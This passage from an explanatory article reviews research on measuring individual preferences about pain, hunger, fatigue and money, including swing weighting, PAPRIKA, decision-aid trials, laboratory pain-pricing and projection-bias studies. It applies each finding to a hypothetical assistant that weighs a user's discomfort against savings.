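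People also tend to bunch their swing weights together. *How well do participants understand the questions asked* (Peasgood, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which swing weighting spread importance more evenly across features than choice experiments did. If the €50 saving deserved a score of 20 but bunching raised it to 60, the assistant would value relief at €83 instead of €250, and would give up the user's comfort for too small a saving.

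Adding up the losses also assumes that one problem is equally bad whether or not the person has another, and Devlin and colleagues' interviews give some reason to doubt this. The interviewers asked 76 people in England whether a one-step improvement was better with no other health problems or with a moderate problem elsewhere. In the two versions of the question, 72% and 75% preferred the improvement with no other problems. Taken at face value, this means that getting rid of pain is worth less to someone who will still be hungry, so pain and hunger together are less bad than the sum of the two. A user who would want €11 for the pain alone and €10 for the missed lunch alone might want only €18 for both. An assistant that added the prices would get €21 and wrongly refuse an offer of €20. However, some people may have picked the option that left them healthier, without comparing the improvements.

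### What one session can predict

Schneider and colleagues tried the online survey on 50 people in the UK, most of whom were under 40 and had a degree. It took them about seven minutes on average. The program built a value set for each person and used it to predict three of that person's choices between pairs of health states. It predicted 80% of the 150 choices correctly, compared with about half expected from guessing.

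Predictions were less accurate when the two states were closer in value. On a scale from 0 to 1, 10% of predictions were wrong when the states were about 0.3 apart, and 26% were wrong when they were 0.1 apart. An assistant has the same difficulty when an offer is close to the user's indifference point. People made the choices a minute or two after the ratings, so the test shows that their answers agreed within one session, not that they would have made the same choices a week later. The pilot also didn't check whether each person's own value set predicted their choices better than the group average would have.

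Even within those seven minutes, 60% of participants gave swing weights that implied a different order from the one they had just given in the ranking step. Four people gave every dimension a weight of 100. The utility of the worst state ranged from −3.2 to 0.7, a spread that probably reflects both real disagreement and difficulty with the questions.

Starting points affected the answers here, as they do in the time trade-off. An earlier version started the sliders for slight, moderate and severe problems at 75, 50 and 25, and 26 of 50 people left the moderate slider at 50. Schneider and colleagues removed the starting values. An assistant that suggests a value for the user to confirm could easily influence the answer in the same way.

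### The same people two weeks later

In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025) gave the survey to the same people twice, two weeks apart. They used the EQ-HWB-S, the nine-item short form of the EQ-HWB. The analysis included 220 Germans, 147 of whom had diabetes or a rheumatic disease.

Only 42% of participants put the same dimension first both times. This affects every other weight, because people score the remaining dimensions against the top one. Agreement on the swing weights was poor (a reliability coefficient below about 0.40) for five of the nine dimensions, including pain and exhaustion, and moderate for the other four. When Moolla and colleagues ranked all the possible states with each person's two formulas, the two rankings correlated at only 0.26 on average.

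The group averages hardly changed between the two sessions. The average loss of utility for a given level of a given dimension was about 0.08, and the sessions differed by only 0.004 on average. Most of the random errors cancelled out across the 220 people.

Suppose a swing weight has a reliability of 0.4, at the top of the poor range. If a user scores pain relief at 100 and the average across users is 70, a hierarchical model would pull the user's score towards the average, to 82. Averaging the user's answers from six separate sessions would raise the reliability to 0.8 if the errors were independent. Few users would sit through the same survey six times, but an assistant could spread a few short questions over several months.

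The true reliability may be lower still, because Moolla and colleagues excluded people who gave more than two illogical answers, such as rating severe problems as better than moderate ones. These people would probably have been less consistent than the rest.

### Why the answers changed

The questions are one likely cause. Peasgood and colleagues watched 27 British adults complete the same survey while thinking aloud. In 18 of the interviews, they found misunderstandings serious enough to invalidate at least one answer. Such misunderstandings affected 30% of people in the swing-weighting task and 56% in the level-rating task.

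Some participants thought 100 meant a complete recovery, so they gave every improvement that score. Others scored how likely each improvement was, and eight participants showed no sign of comparing improvements with the top-ranked one. Many found it confusing that "no problems" scored 100, since having none of something sounds like zero. One man who got the scale the wrong way round called the survey "all really simple and intuitive", so an assistant can't rely on users to notice that they have misunderstood.

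Nobody seriously misunderstood the choice between the worst state and being dead, and 83% of Moolla and colleagues' participants answered it the same way both times. Nearly half of Peasgood and colleagues' participants seriously misunderstood the next task, which was to mark the preferred option on a line, and the resulting scaling factor had a retest reliability of only 0.12. This suggests that confusion caused some of the instability, although picking one of two options is also easier to repeat than placing an exact mark.

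People who misunderstand the questions can also answer consistently, so their answers would appear reliable in a retest. In the German study, 23 people gave illogical level ratings in both sessions.

Inattention probably contributed as well. In the retest, 24 of the 220 participants reported a different level of education than they had two weeks earlier, and four were in a different age group. Few of these changes can have been real. But Peasgood and colleagues did not think the people they watched were disengaged, and many still misread the questions, so checks for careless answers would catch only some of the errors.

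A third possibility is that people had no settled preferences to report. Devlin and colleagues argue that people rarely have a ready-made utility function for health and construct their answers when someone asks. If so, a small change in wording or mood could change someone's answer even if they understood the question perfectly. Some people who tested Schneider and colleagues' survey deliberately changed their order between the ranking and the weighting because the second question was worded differently.

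Preferences can also change for good reasons. Patients may have answered according to how they felt that day, and their symptoms could have changed within two weeks. The patients in the German study were less consistent than the general public, but they were also older, which may explain the difference.

Clearer questions would help users whose answers change because they misread the scale, but not users who have never decided how much an hour of pain is worth to them. Moolla and colleagues call for a study that repeats the survey with an interviewer who corrects misunderstandings, which would help to separate the two causes. If the answers still changed, unsettled preferences would become the more likely explanation.

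Interviewers make mistakes too. In Devlin and colleagues' study, one of the four interviewers never pressed the button that tailored the later questions to each person's earlier answers, so all 17 of that interviewer's participants got standard questions. Nine of the 76 participants gave no improvement a score of 100, although the instructions required that score for the most important one.

### Surveys that adapt to each answer

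People seem to handle simple choices better than scales, so another approach is to keep the choices but select them more carefully with an adaptive survey.

One such method is PAPRIKA, short for Potentially All Pairwise RanKings of all possible Alternatives. Each question shows two options that differ in only two features. In *Vaccine decision making in New Zealand*, for example, people chose between two imaginary vaccines or answered that they were equally good. For the clinic appointment, the user might choose between no pain at full price and moderate pain with €15 off, and then between lunch on time at full price and a missed lunch with €15 off. If the user pays full price to avoid the pain but accepts a missed lunch for €15 off, the program can work out that avoiding the pain matters more to the user than having lunch on time, so it doesn't have to ask the user to compare the two.

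Such inferences save time, but if the user picked the wrong option in the question about lunch, every conclusion that depends on that answer could be wrong. The program also wouldn't ask the questions that might reveal the error.

Sullivan and colleagues (2020) surveyed 5,112 adults in New Zealand and used PAPRIKA to build personal value sets (*A new tool for creating personal and social EQ-5D-5L value sets*). *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* reports that the method requires at least 20 comparisons per person and that almost half of a subsample with high-quality answers found the questions difficult.

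Adaptive conjoint analysis also shows pairs of options, but people rate how strongly they prefer one to the other. The program uses each person's earlier answers to try to pair options they like almost equally, because those comparisons are the most informative.

How much an adaptive survey helps depends on how consistently the user answers. If someone always answers according to a fixed price between €0 and €45, ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the range will find that price to within about 4 cents. For the erratic user in the earlier example, ten evenly spaced offers gave a standard error of about €12.50. Even if an adaptive survey made all ten offers at exactly the true price, the error would still be about €10.50, because that user's answers are partly random.

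*OP79 Innovations In Measuring And Valuing Outcomes* (Mukuria, 2025) compared three British studies that valued the EQ-HWB-S. One used video interviews with time trade-offs and ordinary choice experiments (600 people), one used PAPRIKA (300), and one used the online personal utility survey with swing weights (300). Pain, daily activities, mobility and sadness or depression were the most important dimensions in all three.

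The weights still differed. PAPRIKA gave less weight to mobility and more to cognition, which covers problems such as poor concentration. The worst state had a utility of −0.51 with PAPRIKA, −0.38 in the interviews and −0.15 with swing weights. PAPRIKA also lost the most data, because 44% of its participants failed quality criteria that the researchers had set in advance, such as a minimum time. About 16% of answers or respondents in the swing-weighting study were inconsistent or illogical, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that swing weighting is more dependable. The comparison is also of group weights, so it doesn't show which method would better predict what one person chooses.

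People seem to like PAPRIKA. *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making* asked participants to rate five methods after trying them on an imaginary treatment decision. On a five-point scale, they gave PAPRIKA 4.0 for letting them express which treatment they preferred, compared with 3.3 for giving weights directly, though they found PAPRIKA slightly more complex. Users are more likely to finish a survey that seems to capture what they want, but the ratings don't measure whether PAPRIKA captured it accurately.

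### Trials with patients who face a decision

Doctors and researchers already use similar exercises, called values clarification methods, to help patients choose a treatment. These range from lists of pros and cons to adaptive surveys, and many are part of a decision aid, a leaflet or website that explains the options. Trials of these methods are closer to an assistant's task than the valuation studies are, because they measure whether a person's stated preferences match the choice they then make.

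*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021), the main meta-analysis, covers randomized trials of 43 exercises. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by four percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6) in the 11 trials that measured this. In 14 trials, they also reduced decisional conflict (how uncertain, uninformed or unsupported a person feels about a decision) by 0.20 standard deviations, which would be about 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 14.

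The exercises that best matched choices to values used multicriteria decision analysis. The patient says how much each feature matters, and a program calculates which option fits best. A personal utility function works in much the same way. But the measure of success favours these programs, as Witteman and colleagues acknowledge. If a patient enters values, sees which treatment fits those values and picks it, the trial counts a match, even if the patient misunderstood the scale, as many of Peasgood and colleagues' participants did.

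About half of the 43 trials involved real decisions, and their results vary. In a trial by Montgomery and colleagues with 742 pregnant women who had previously had a caesarean, decision analysis reduced decisional conflict and led to more vaginal births. In a trial by Kennedy and colleagues with 894 women who had heavy periods, those who discussed their preferences in an interview were less likely to have invasive treatment, while information alone did not affect treatment. But adaptive conjoint analysis did not reduce regret or improve satisfaction among 374 women with abnormal bleeding.

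Two of the trials concerned knee pain. In one, Fraenkel and colleagues gave an adaptive survey to people aged 60 or over who were choosing among five treatments, and it made them feel more confident and better prepared to discuss the decision. In the other, by de Achaval and colleagues, 208 people with knee osteoarthritis considered whether to have a knee replacement. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* that decisional conflict fell between the start and end of this trial, but that the groups did not differ significantly. Witteman and colleagues nevertheless list the trial's adaptive survey as reducing decisional conflict.

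Yılmaz and colleagues ran their own experiment with 282 people in the Netherlands who had had cancers other than lung cancer. Participants imagined having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and radiotherapy. One group only read about the options, another also ranked six features of the treatments, and a third completed 12 comparisons in an adaptive survey. The survey did not reduce decisional conflict, which averaged 24.6 points in the survey group and 20.2 in the group that only read about the options, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

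The adaptive survey seemed to bring people's choices closer to their values. The odds of a match were about 2.4 times as high as with information alone and 1.9 times as high as with ranking. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers devised the measure after collecting the data, and they inferred people's values from the adaptive survey in one group but from a ranking in the other two. Some of the apparent benefit may come from that difference in measurement.

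The survey also shifted the average preference between surgery and radiotherapy by more than a point on a ten-point scale, so eliciting preferences can evidently change them. This may be welcome if the user notices something they had overlooked, but an assistant that asks many questions about pain could make the user worry about it more.

More recent trials test whole decision aids, so they can't isolate the effect of an exercise. In *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid*, Chinese-speaking participants in Hong Kong chose between face-to-face and online therapy for depression. Decisional conflict fell more with the aid than without it. People who used the aid felt better informed and supported and rated the decision itself more favourably, but they weren't significantly clearer about their values. *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults* found no extra benefit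 for patients. Ordinary counselling had already cut their average conflict score from 57 to 10, which left little for a decision aid to improve.

### Personal utilities in the clinic

The main argument for measuring individuals is that an average is a poor guide to any one patient's preferences. *Enhancing Patient Participation* cites a larger British study by Schneider and colleagues in which age, religion, having children and other characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation in people's health preferences. Some of the remaining 92% must be noise. If only 40% of the variation reflected lasting differences, as with a swing weight of reliability 0.4, those characteristics would explain about 20% of the lasting differences. A doctor or an assistant who guessed a person's preferences from those characteristics would still miss most of how that person's preferences differ from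 other people's.

*Enhancing Patient Participation* proposes a spreadsheet called PUSH (Personal Utility Set for Healthcare), which a clinician and patient would complete together. The clinician would predict the patient's health under each treatment, and the spreadsheet would score the predictions with the patient's own utilities. In the earlier example, medication would ease the patient's severe depression but worsen their pain and make usual activities harder, so their utility would fall from 0.63 to 0.60. Talking therapy would help the depression less but have no side effects, and would raise utility to 0.69.

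Unstable weights would affect some of these conclusions more than others. The patient scored anxiety or depression at 70, pain at 80 and usual activities at 45. If the anxiety or depression score rose above about 83, medication would go from slightly worse than the patient's current state to slightly better. Therapy would still rank above medication even if that score rose to 100. The pain score would have to fall below 25, with the other scores unchanged, for medication to rank above therapy. The proposal expects the clinician to run this kind of check, which takes seconds.

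To save time, PUSH replaces swing weighting with questions about how important it is to avoid the worst level of each dimension. It also uses a seven-point scale instead of comparisons with being dead. These questions are easier, but nobody has shown that they give more accurate or more repeatable answers, and its developers have not yet run a formal trial.

They dismiss test-retest reliability over two weeks as irrelevant to a decision made on a single day. This is reasonable if the patient's preferences have changed between tests, since the decision should reflect what the patient wants at the time. It is much less convincing if the patient misread the scale or gave the first number that came to mind. A patient may also have to live with a treatment for years, and then it matters whether they would have chosen differently two weeks later.

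The argument works best when an assistant asks about this afternoon's appointment and uses the answer only for that decision. If the assistant stores the user's weights in January and applies them to a different booking in March, the weights need to be stable. The assistant would also have no clinician to notice that a user in obvious pain had scored pain relief at 10.

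## Laboratory experiments with real pain, hunger and tiredness

People who answer interviews and surveys usually have to imagine the discomfort. In a laboratory, researchers can produce a mild discomfort, let people feel it, and offer them money to bear more of it. The researchers carry out at least some of the choices, so participants bear the consequences of a careless answer. Researchers can also change one circumstance at a time, such as how hungry people are when they answer, and see whether people require a different amount of money.

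### Putting a price on real pain

In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* (2009), Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues sold people relief from electric shocks. In each round, a participant felt one sample shock, received either 40p or 80p, and then bid some of that money to avoid 15 more shocks.

People bid in an auction where the winners paid a price that did not depend on their own offer, which gave them a reason to bid honestly. Suppose avoiding 15 shocks is worth 25p to someone. If they bid 15p and the price is 20p, they get shocks they would have paid 20p to avoid. If they bid 35p and the price is 30p, they pay 5p more than the relief is worth to them. A bid of 25p avoids both mistakes.

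Even with this incentive, people had no fixed price for a given shock. They bid more to avoid medium pain when they had recently felt mild pain than when they had recently felt strong pain. Doubling the money in hand from 40p to 80p roughly doubled their bids. An extra 40p barely changes anyone's wealth, so wealth is a poor explanation for the higher bids. People seem to have judged the pain against other recent pain, and the price as a share of the money in front of them.

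An assistant could easily cause the second effect by accident. If it asked how much of a €20 travel voucher the user would spend to avoid an hour of knee pain, the user might name about twice as much as with a €10 voucher. The assistant could not control the first effect. The user might pay a lot to avoid moderate pain after a week of mild twinges, but much less after a terrible night.

Slimani, Rainville and Roy (2021), in *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making*, found a similar effect when they paid people to accept shocks. The shocks ranged from barely painful to the most each person could tolerate. One group saw offers spread evenly between $0 and $5, and another between $0 and $10. The second group wanted more money for the same pain. The choice surveys gave reason to suspect that the range of amounts affects prices, and here it did with real shocks.

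The price also rose faster than the pain. Slimani and colleagues estimated an indifference point for each pain strength, and a quadratic curve fit these points best. Suppose the price is proportional to the square of the pain, and the example user wants €11 for an hour at 5 out of 10. At 7 out of 10, the user would want 11 × (7/5)², or about €21.60. An assistant that scaled the price in direct proportion to the pain would get only €15.40, and would wrongly accept €18.

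The evidence for the curve is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the range. In *eLife*'s public reviews of Slimani and colleagues' preprint, one reviewer pointed out that the researchers had not measured pain during the choices. If the stronger shocks hurt more than their place on the scale implied, the price might rise in a straight line with the pain people felt. Another reviewer noted that the curve improved the fit only slightly. On a measure where lower is better, the curve scored 58, 60 and 57 for the three groups, and a straight line scored 60, 60 and 59. The unequal steps between pain levels in Wang, Rowen and colleagues' survey offer some independent support for the curve.

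### Prices compared with ratings

The amount of money someone requires to accept pain might describe the pain better than a rating does. Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 330 healthy volunteers in Zurich, reported in *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*. Each person felt one painful stimulus and rated it on three standard scales. They then chose repeatedly between 10 Swiss francs (CHF) with no more pain and a larger sum with the same pain again. If someone first accepted the pain at CHF 20, their price was the extra CHF 10. A computer picked one choice at random and the researchers carried it out.

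In two of the experiments, half the participants received a weaker stimulus than the other half. In the third, everyone received the same heat, but half had a painkilling cream on their arm and half had a placebo.

| Experiment | Mean rating, less pain | Mean rating, more pain | Mean price, less pain | Mean price, more pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock, weaker or stronger | 49 | 59 | CHF 5.59 | CHF 16.43 |
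| Heat for 5 seconds, 48°C or 50°C | 39 | 54 | CHF 4.53 | CHF 18.11 |
| Heat at 50°C, painkiller or placebo | 67 | 56 | CHF 5.19 | CHF 20.66 |

The prices differed clearly between the groups in every experiment. The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, barely differed, and in the third experiment the painkiller group rated the pain higher than the placebo group did. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that people given the painkiller expected to feel nothing, so when they felt some pain, they decided that they must have the placebo and rated the pain highly.

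This is strong evidence that money is useful for comparing groups in a drug trial, where everyone in a group receives the same treatment. It is weaker evidence that money is useful for an assistant, which needs to know how one person differs from the next. The test favours a method that gets similar answers from everyone who felt the same stimulus, so a method that removed real differences between people would do very well.

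The prices were also only weakly correlated with how much pain each person reported. On the most common rating scale, the correlations were 0.18, 0.32 and −0.15 in the three experiments. These figures would give an assistant little basis for raising the price if a user rated their pain at 8 instead of 5. Garagnani and colleagues measured each price twice, once with an ordered list and once with separate questions in random order. The correlations between the two prices were 0.60, 0.83 and 0.91, but people gave both in a single session, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would name the same price a week later.

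Converting these sums into hourly rates doesn't make sense either. At CHF 18.11 for five seconds, an hour of the hotter stimulus would cost about CHF 13,000, whereas scaling down from ten years in the time trade-off gave €0.86 for an hour of moderate pain. People probably charge something for agreeing to be hurt at all, however briefly, and multiplying by 720, the number of five-second periods in an hour, counts that charge 720 times.

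Researchers can estimate one person's price for a fixed pain fairly quickly. *Distraction from pain depends on task demands and motivation* describes an experiment in which each participant received 26 offers of up to 3 Canadian dollars to accept heat that they would rate at 60 out of 100. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each participant's answers and calculated the amount that person would accept 95% of the time. They did this for each person because people differ markedly in how they weigh money against pain. However, 26 offers is a lot for an assistant to make about one discomfort, and these participants had just felt similar heat.

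Asking a relative instead of the user may bias the answer. In *The effect of uncertainty on pain decisions for self and others*, participants from 63 pairs could bid money to reduce pain for themselves, a romantic partner or a stranger. On average, they bid 8.06 units for themselves, 9.30 for a partner and 9.53 for a stranger. A husband who answers for his wife may therefore put a higher price on her pain than she would, although this 15% gap is small compared with most errors in this field.

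### How effort reduces the value of a reward

Tiredness is harder to sell than a shock because researchers can't switch it on for five seconds. They usually study effort instead, by asking how much work people will do for a reward and how this changes as they tire. Effort discounting is the loss in a reward's value caused by the work needed to get it. A common formula is

SV = R − kE²,

where SV is the subjective value of the offer, *R* is the reward, *E* is the effort, and *k* shows how much this person minds effort. Because the formula squares the effort, doubling it quadruples the cost.

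Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, added tiredness to this formula. In each round, 36 people chose between resting for five seconds to earn one credit and squeezing a handgrip to earn six, eight or ten. The squeeze took between 30% and 48% of their maximum strength, and credits counted towards a cash bonus. The new formula is

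SV = R − F × kE²,

where *F* is fatigue and starts at 1.

Müller and colleagues coded rewards and efforts in steps from 2 to 6, and gave resting a value of 1. For a person with a *k* of 0.1, an offer with a reward of 4 and an effort of 4 is worth 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2.4 when they are fresh, so they will usually work. Once their fatigue has doubled, the same offer is worth 4 − 2 × 0.1 × 16 = 0.8, so they will usually rest. An offer with a reward of 6 and an effort of 2 is still worth 5.2 to them.

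Fatigue has two parts in this model. The recoverable part rises with each squeeze and falls with each rest. The other part only rises. Müller and colleagues call it unrecoverable, meaning only that short rests during the session did not remove it, though a meal or a night's sleep might.

The participants' choices changed much as the formula predicts. Before the main task, they made similar choices with breaks and had to carry out only a random tenth of them. They accepted at least 95% of the offers that would appear again later. The main task had 216 rounds and no breaks, and they had to carry out every choice. They gradually began to refuse offers they had accepted before, especially the harder ones. A second group of 40 people rated their tiredness after every squeeze or rest. Their ratings rose with effort and fell after rest, but the size of the reward made no difference. Müller and colleagues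 can't fully rule out that boredom caused the slower change.

Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*, asked 20 people to choose, with no money involved, between a guaranteed amount of squeezing and a coin flip between a larger amount and none. The participants made these choices first when rested, and then between bouts of squeezing that continued until they mostly failed to reach the target. The researchers assumed that how much people dislike an effort of size *x* is given by x^ρ, so a higher ρ (rho) means that each further unit of effort adds more to the dislike. The average ρ was 1.39 when people were rested, and it rose by 0.49 when they were tired.

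Suppose a coin flip decides whether a person does 60 units of effort or none. The person is indifferent between the flip and doing *S* units for certain when S^ρ = ½ × 60^ρ. *S* rises from about 36 units when ρ is 1.39 to about 41 when ρ is 1.88, so a tired person would do about five more units for certain than a rested one to avoid the risk of 60. A separate group who made the choices twice without the exhausting bouts showed no such change.

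Five of the 20 instead took more risks when tired, apparently for a chance to do nothing. An assistant that assumed every tired user becomes more cautious about effort would be wrong about some of them. The participants knew that they would carry out ten of their choices at the end of the session. They may have correctly expected to be tired then, or assumed that they would feel the same later as they did when choosing, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

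Both experiments show how tiredness changes the price people put on effort, not what they would pay to avoid being tired. They are relevant to whether a user should walk 5 km across the city for a refund at the end of a long day. If the assistant learned the user's price for walking on a Saturday morning, it should expect that price to be too low on a Thursday evening. The experiments are much less relevant to whether the user should take a 6 a.m. flight to save €60, because that depends on how bad it would be to feel exhausted the next day.

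### Choosing between mental effort and heat

People can also trade one discomfort directly for another. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020) gave volunteers at McGill University a choice between 20 seconds of painful heat on the forearm and 20 seconds of a memory task. In the task, letters appear one at a time and the person says whether each matches the letter a set number of places earlier. This is easy at one place back and very hard at four.

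The researchers adjusted the speed of the task to each person's ability and the heat to each person's sensitivity. They paired five levels of difficulty with five levels of pain, from 10 to 80 out of 100, and offered each pair twice. People immediately got whichever they chose.

People took the heat more often when the task was harder and less often when the heat was stronger. At the most extreme pairing, they accepted pain at 80 out of 100 to avoid the hardest task about 28% of the time. The average over all 25 pairings was also about 28%, so people generally preferred to do the task.

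People may have shown that preference partly because the researchers did not penalize poor performance, so they could choose the hardest task and make little effort. Accuracy stayed above chance at every level, which suggests that most people did try. But more of them might have chosen the painful heat if the task had been a tax return with a fine for mistakes.

In the best-fitting model, unpleasantness again rose with the square of the effort level, so remembering four letters back was four times as unpleasant as remembering two back, measured in units of pain. The shape of this curve depends on how the researchers set the levels, and they matched the task to people's performance rather than to how hard it felt.

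This design has an advantage for an assistant because it avoids money, so people's choices can't depend on whether they have 40p or 80p in hand. The interviews on health states suggested asking how many hours of hunger would be as bad as an hour of knee pain. Vogel and colleagues found that people who have just felt two very different discomforts can weigh one against the other in a fairly orderly way.

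### Hunger and the hot-cold empathy gap

A hungry person values food more, and that is not a mistake if they are about to eat it. The mistake comes when they choose for a time when they won't be hungry. Projection bias is the tendency to expect future preferences to be more like present ones than they will be. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, the economists who named it, described it with a simple formula:

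predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state.

A person with an α of 0 predicts perfectly, while one with an α of 1 assumes that they will always feel as they do now. Suppose someone would pay €12 for a large takeaway when hungry but only €4 when full. If they are hungry now and order for an evening when they will have already eaten, with an α of 0.5 they expect the meal to be worth €8 to them and could overspend by up to €4.

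In *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences*, De-Magistris and Gracia (2016) tested for this bias with a cheese auction in Spain. People arrived hungry at 1 p.m. and bid in three rounds on four kinds of cheese. The researchers then fed them until they were full, and they bid in three more rounds. A random draw decided which round and which cheese would count. The winners would get the cheese the next day, either at 1 p.m. before lunch or at 3 p.m. after it.

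People bid more for the cheese when hungry than when full, whichever delivery time they had. The gap was larger for delivery before lunch. Their hunger while bidding should not have affected the cheese's value, because it would arrive a day later.

Part of the fall in bids could come from repeating the auction rather than from eating, because everyone bid hungry first and full second, and no comparison group went without the meal. However, bids did not change significantly between the second and third rounds, just before the meal. For the plain cheese, the fall after eating was only marginally significant. People also bid more for cheese arriving before lunch than after it. De-Magistris and Gracia count this as projection bias, but it could simply be good planning, since those people expected to be hungry when the cheese came.

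Other experiments found similar effects. De-Magistris and Gracia describe one in which office workers chose a snack for the following week. Those who were hungry when they chose were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, even for a time when they expected to be full. In another, hungry shoppers who ate a small piece of food before entering a grocery shop kept more closely to their shopping lists.

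Hunger can also affect choices unrelated to food. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger Increases Delay Discounting of Food and Non-Food Rewards*, tested the same people after a fast and after a meal. When hungry, they were more inclined to choose a small reward soon over a larger one later. The effect was strongest for food but also appeared for money and music downloads. A hungry user could therefore mind the missed lunch more and also care less about the clinic's €15 if it were paid a month later.

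Projection bias is part of what the economist George Loewenstein called the hot-cold empathy gap. People who are calm, fed and comfortable (a "cold" state) underestimate how much pain or hunger will change what they want, and people who are in pain or hungry (a "hot" state) underestimate how much their wishes will change once it passes. The Singapore survey on pain relief in childbirth may be an example.

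Brain imaging may help explain the gap. Coll and colleagues (2022), as reported by Neuroscience News, scanned people while they decided whether to accept future pain. The brain activity that predicted their decisions overlapped with the response to unpleasant pictures but was distinct from the response to pain itself. Thinking about pain may therefore be a poor guide to how it feels, though a scan can't measure how far off anyone's price is.

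### When real choices differ from imagined ones

People may avoid a discomfort more strongly when they will really have to bear it than when the question is hypothetical. If so, an assistant that relied on hypothetical answers would accept too many offers on the user's behalf. Müller and colleagues' participants refused more work in the main task, where they had to carry out every choice, than when they had to carry out a tenth of their choices. But they accepted most offers early in the main task and refused more as it went on, so growing fatigue explains much of the difference, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of real consequences.

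Conversely, people may choose pain that they said they would pay to avoid. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues with 55 students. After feeling a mild electric shock, 76% said that they would pay part of an imagined $5 to avoid feeling it again. The researchers then left each student alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave the same shock. Twenty-five of the students (45%) pressed it at least once, and the result held among those who had said they would pay.

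Students who shocked themselves did not report being more bored than the others, so boredom may not be the reason. They may have been curious, or wanted some sensation. The price they had named did not predict what they did in an empty room. Similarly, a user's price for an hour in the clinic's waiting room may depend on whether they have something to read, and an assistant that asks only about the knee would miss this.

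### From volunteers to people with lasting pain

These experiments use brief, safe discomforts because ethics committees would not allow much else. The participants know when the pain will end and that it will do no damage, and they can usually leave. A person with arthritis has none of these assurances, and may also be losing sleep or worrying about work.

The participants are also unusual. The mean age was 21 in Vogel and colleagues' study and 25 in Müller and colleagues'. The Vogel and Garagnani teams both excluded people with chronic pain. People who dread pain are also less likely to sign up for an experiment that advertises it, so the average prices are probably too low even for healthy adults. Garagnani and colleagues say that researchers should test the method on patients before using it in a clinic, and that pain caused by a device differs from pain that arises by itself.

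For these reasons, an assistant should not use any price from these experiments. But the factors that change prices, such as the range of offers, recent pain or an empty stomach, may also apply to its users. If these factors can shift the price people put on a shock they have just felt, they can probably shift the price of an imagined hour of knee pain at least as much.

But these patterns don't clearly predict how someone who is in pain every day would value more pain. In Vlaev and colleagues' auction, people put a lower price on medium pain after strong pain, which suggests that a user with severe arthritis would ask for little money to accept another hour of moderate pain. Slimani and colleagues' curve suggests the reverse if the new pain adds to the old, because the curve is steeper at higher levels of pain. For a user whose pain is normally 6 out of 10, a rise to 7 would add 7² − 6²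 = 13 units on that curve, compared with 1 unit for a rise from 0 to 1. Getting this wrong would do the most harm to the users who suffer most, so an assistant should ask them directly rather than adjust a healthy person's price.

A low price from such a user also needs careful interpretation. Someone who has had years of severe pain may ask for only €3 to bear another hour because they have stopped expecting relief. They may truly be willing to accept €3, but that amount could still be a poor measure of how much the hour hurts.

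### When an assistant should ask

If the user is already in discomfort, the best time to ask about it is right away, because the discomfort is part of the decision. A user with an aching back on a station platform knows how bad the ache is and can say whether an €8 upgrade to a seat is worth it.

The clinic's offer is harder to judge because the user has to answer before the discomfort begins. Suppose the offer arrives just after a large breakfast. Lunch will be worth €7 to the user at lunchtime, but it would be worth only €2 to someone as full as the user is now. With an α of 0.7, the user predicts 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 2 = €3.50. Adding €11 for the hour of pain gives €14.50, so the user tells the assistant to accept the €15, and regrets it at one o'clock. With an α of 0.4, the prediction is €5 and the total is €16, so the user rightly refuses.

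The assistant can't correct the answer with the formula unless it knows the user's α, and the cheese auction does not provide a value even for the average person. It could remind the user of the last time they missed lunch, but memories of discomfort also contain errors. It would be better to use an answer the user gave while hungry on another day.

This means recording, with each answer, how much pain the user was in, how tired they were, when they had last eaten, and what sums of money the question mentioned. An answer given in one state should count for less in a different one. If a hungry user names a price for waiting at 12:55, that price is a reasonable guide to other lunchtimes when they are hungry, but a bad basis for a standing instruction about afternoon appointments.

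Sorting answers by bodily state leaves fewer answers for each state, so each estimate is less precise. For the erratic user in the earlier example, dividing 40 answers equally among four states would double the standard error, from about €6.25 overall to about €12.50 in each state. If hunger shifts the user's price by only €3, the assistant would do better to combine the answers, but if it shifts the price by €30, the combined figure would be wrong in every state.

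Answering questions is also uncomfortable. Vogel and colleagues' volunteers sometimes chose strong heat to avoid 20 seconds of hard thinking, and a user who is exhausted or in pain will not welcome a seven-minute survey. At such times the assistant should ask one simple question about the current offer, such as whether the user would wait another hour for €15. It can ask longer sets of questions after the user has rested, but it should treat the answers as predictions by someone who feels well.

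Sometimes a user's answers in two states conflict, and they have to decide in advance. On a Sunday, a user may tell the assistant always to book the cheapest flight, but at 4:30 on the morning of departure they would happily pay €60 to go back to sleep. The tired user is the better judge of how the early start feels, but the Sunday user may better judge what €60 is worth, since discomfort can make people impatient and careless about money they will need later. Neither answer should automatically override the other. The assistant could remind the Sunday user what they said at the airport last time, then let them choose.

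## Reports from daily life and records of past choices

Reminding the user of their last 6 a.m. flight helps only if they remember it accurately. So far, "utility" has meant decision utility, the strength of preference behind a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad something feels while it is happening, added up over time. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been. An assistant could reasonably try to increase any of these, and the best booking sometimes depends on which one it chooses.

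### How people remember pain

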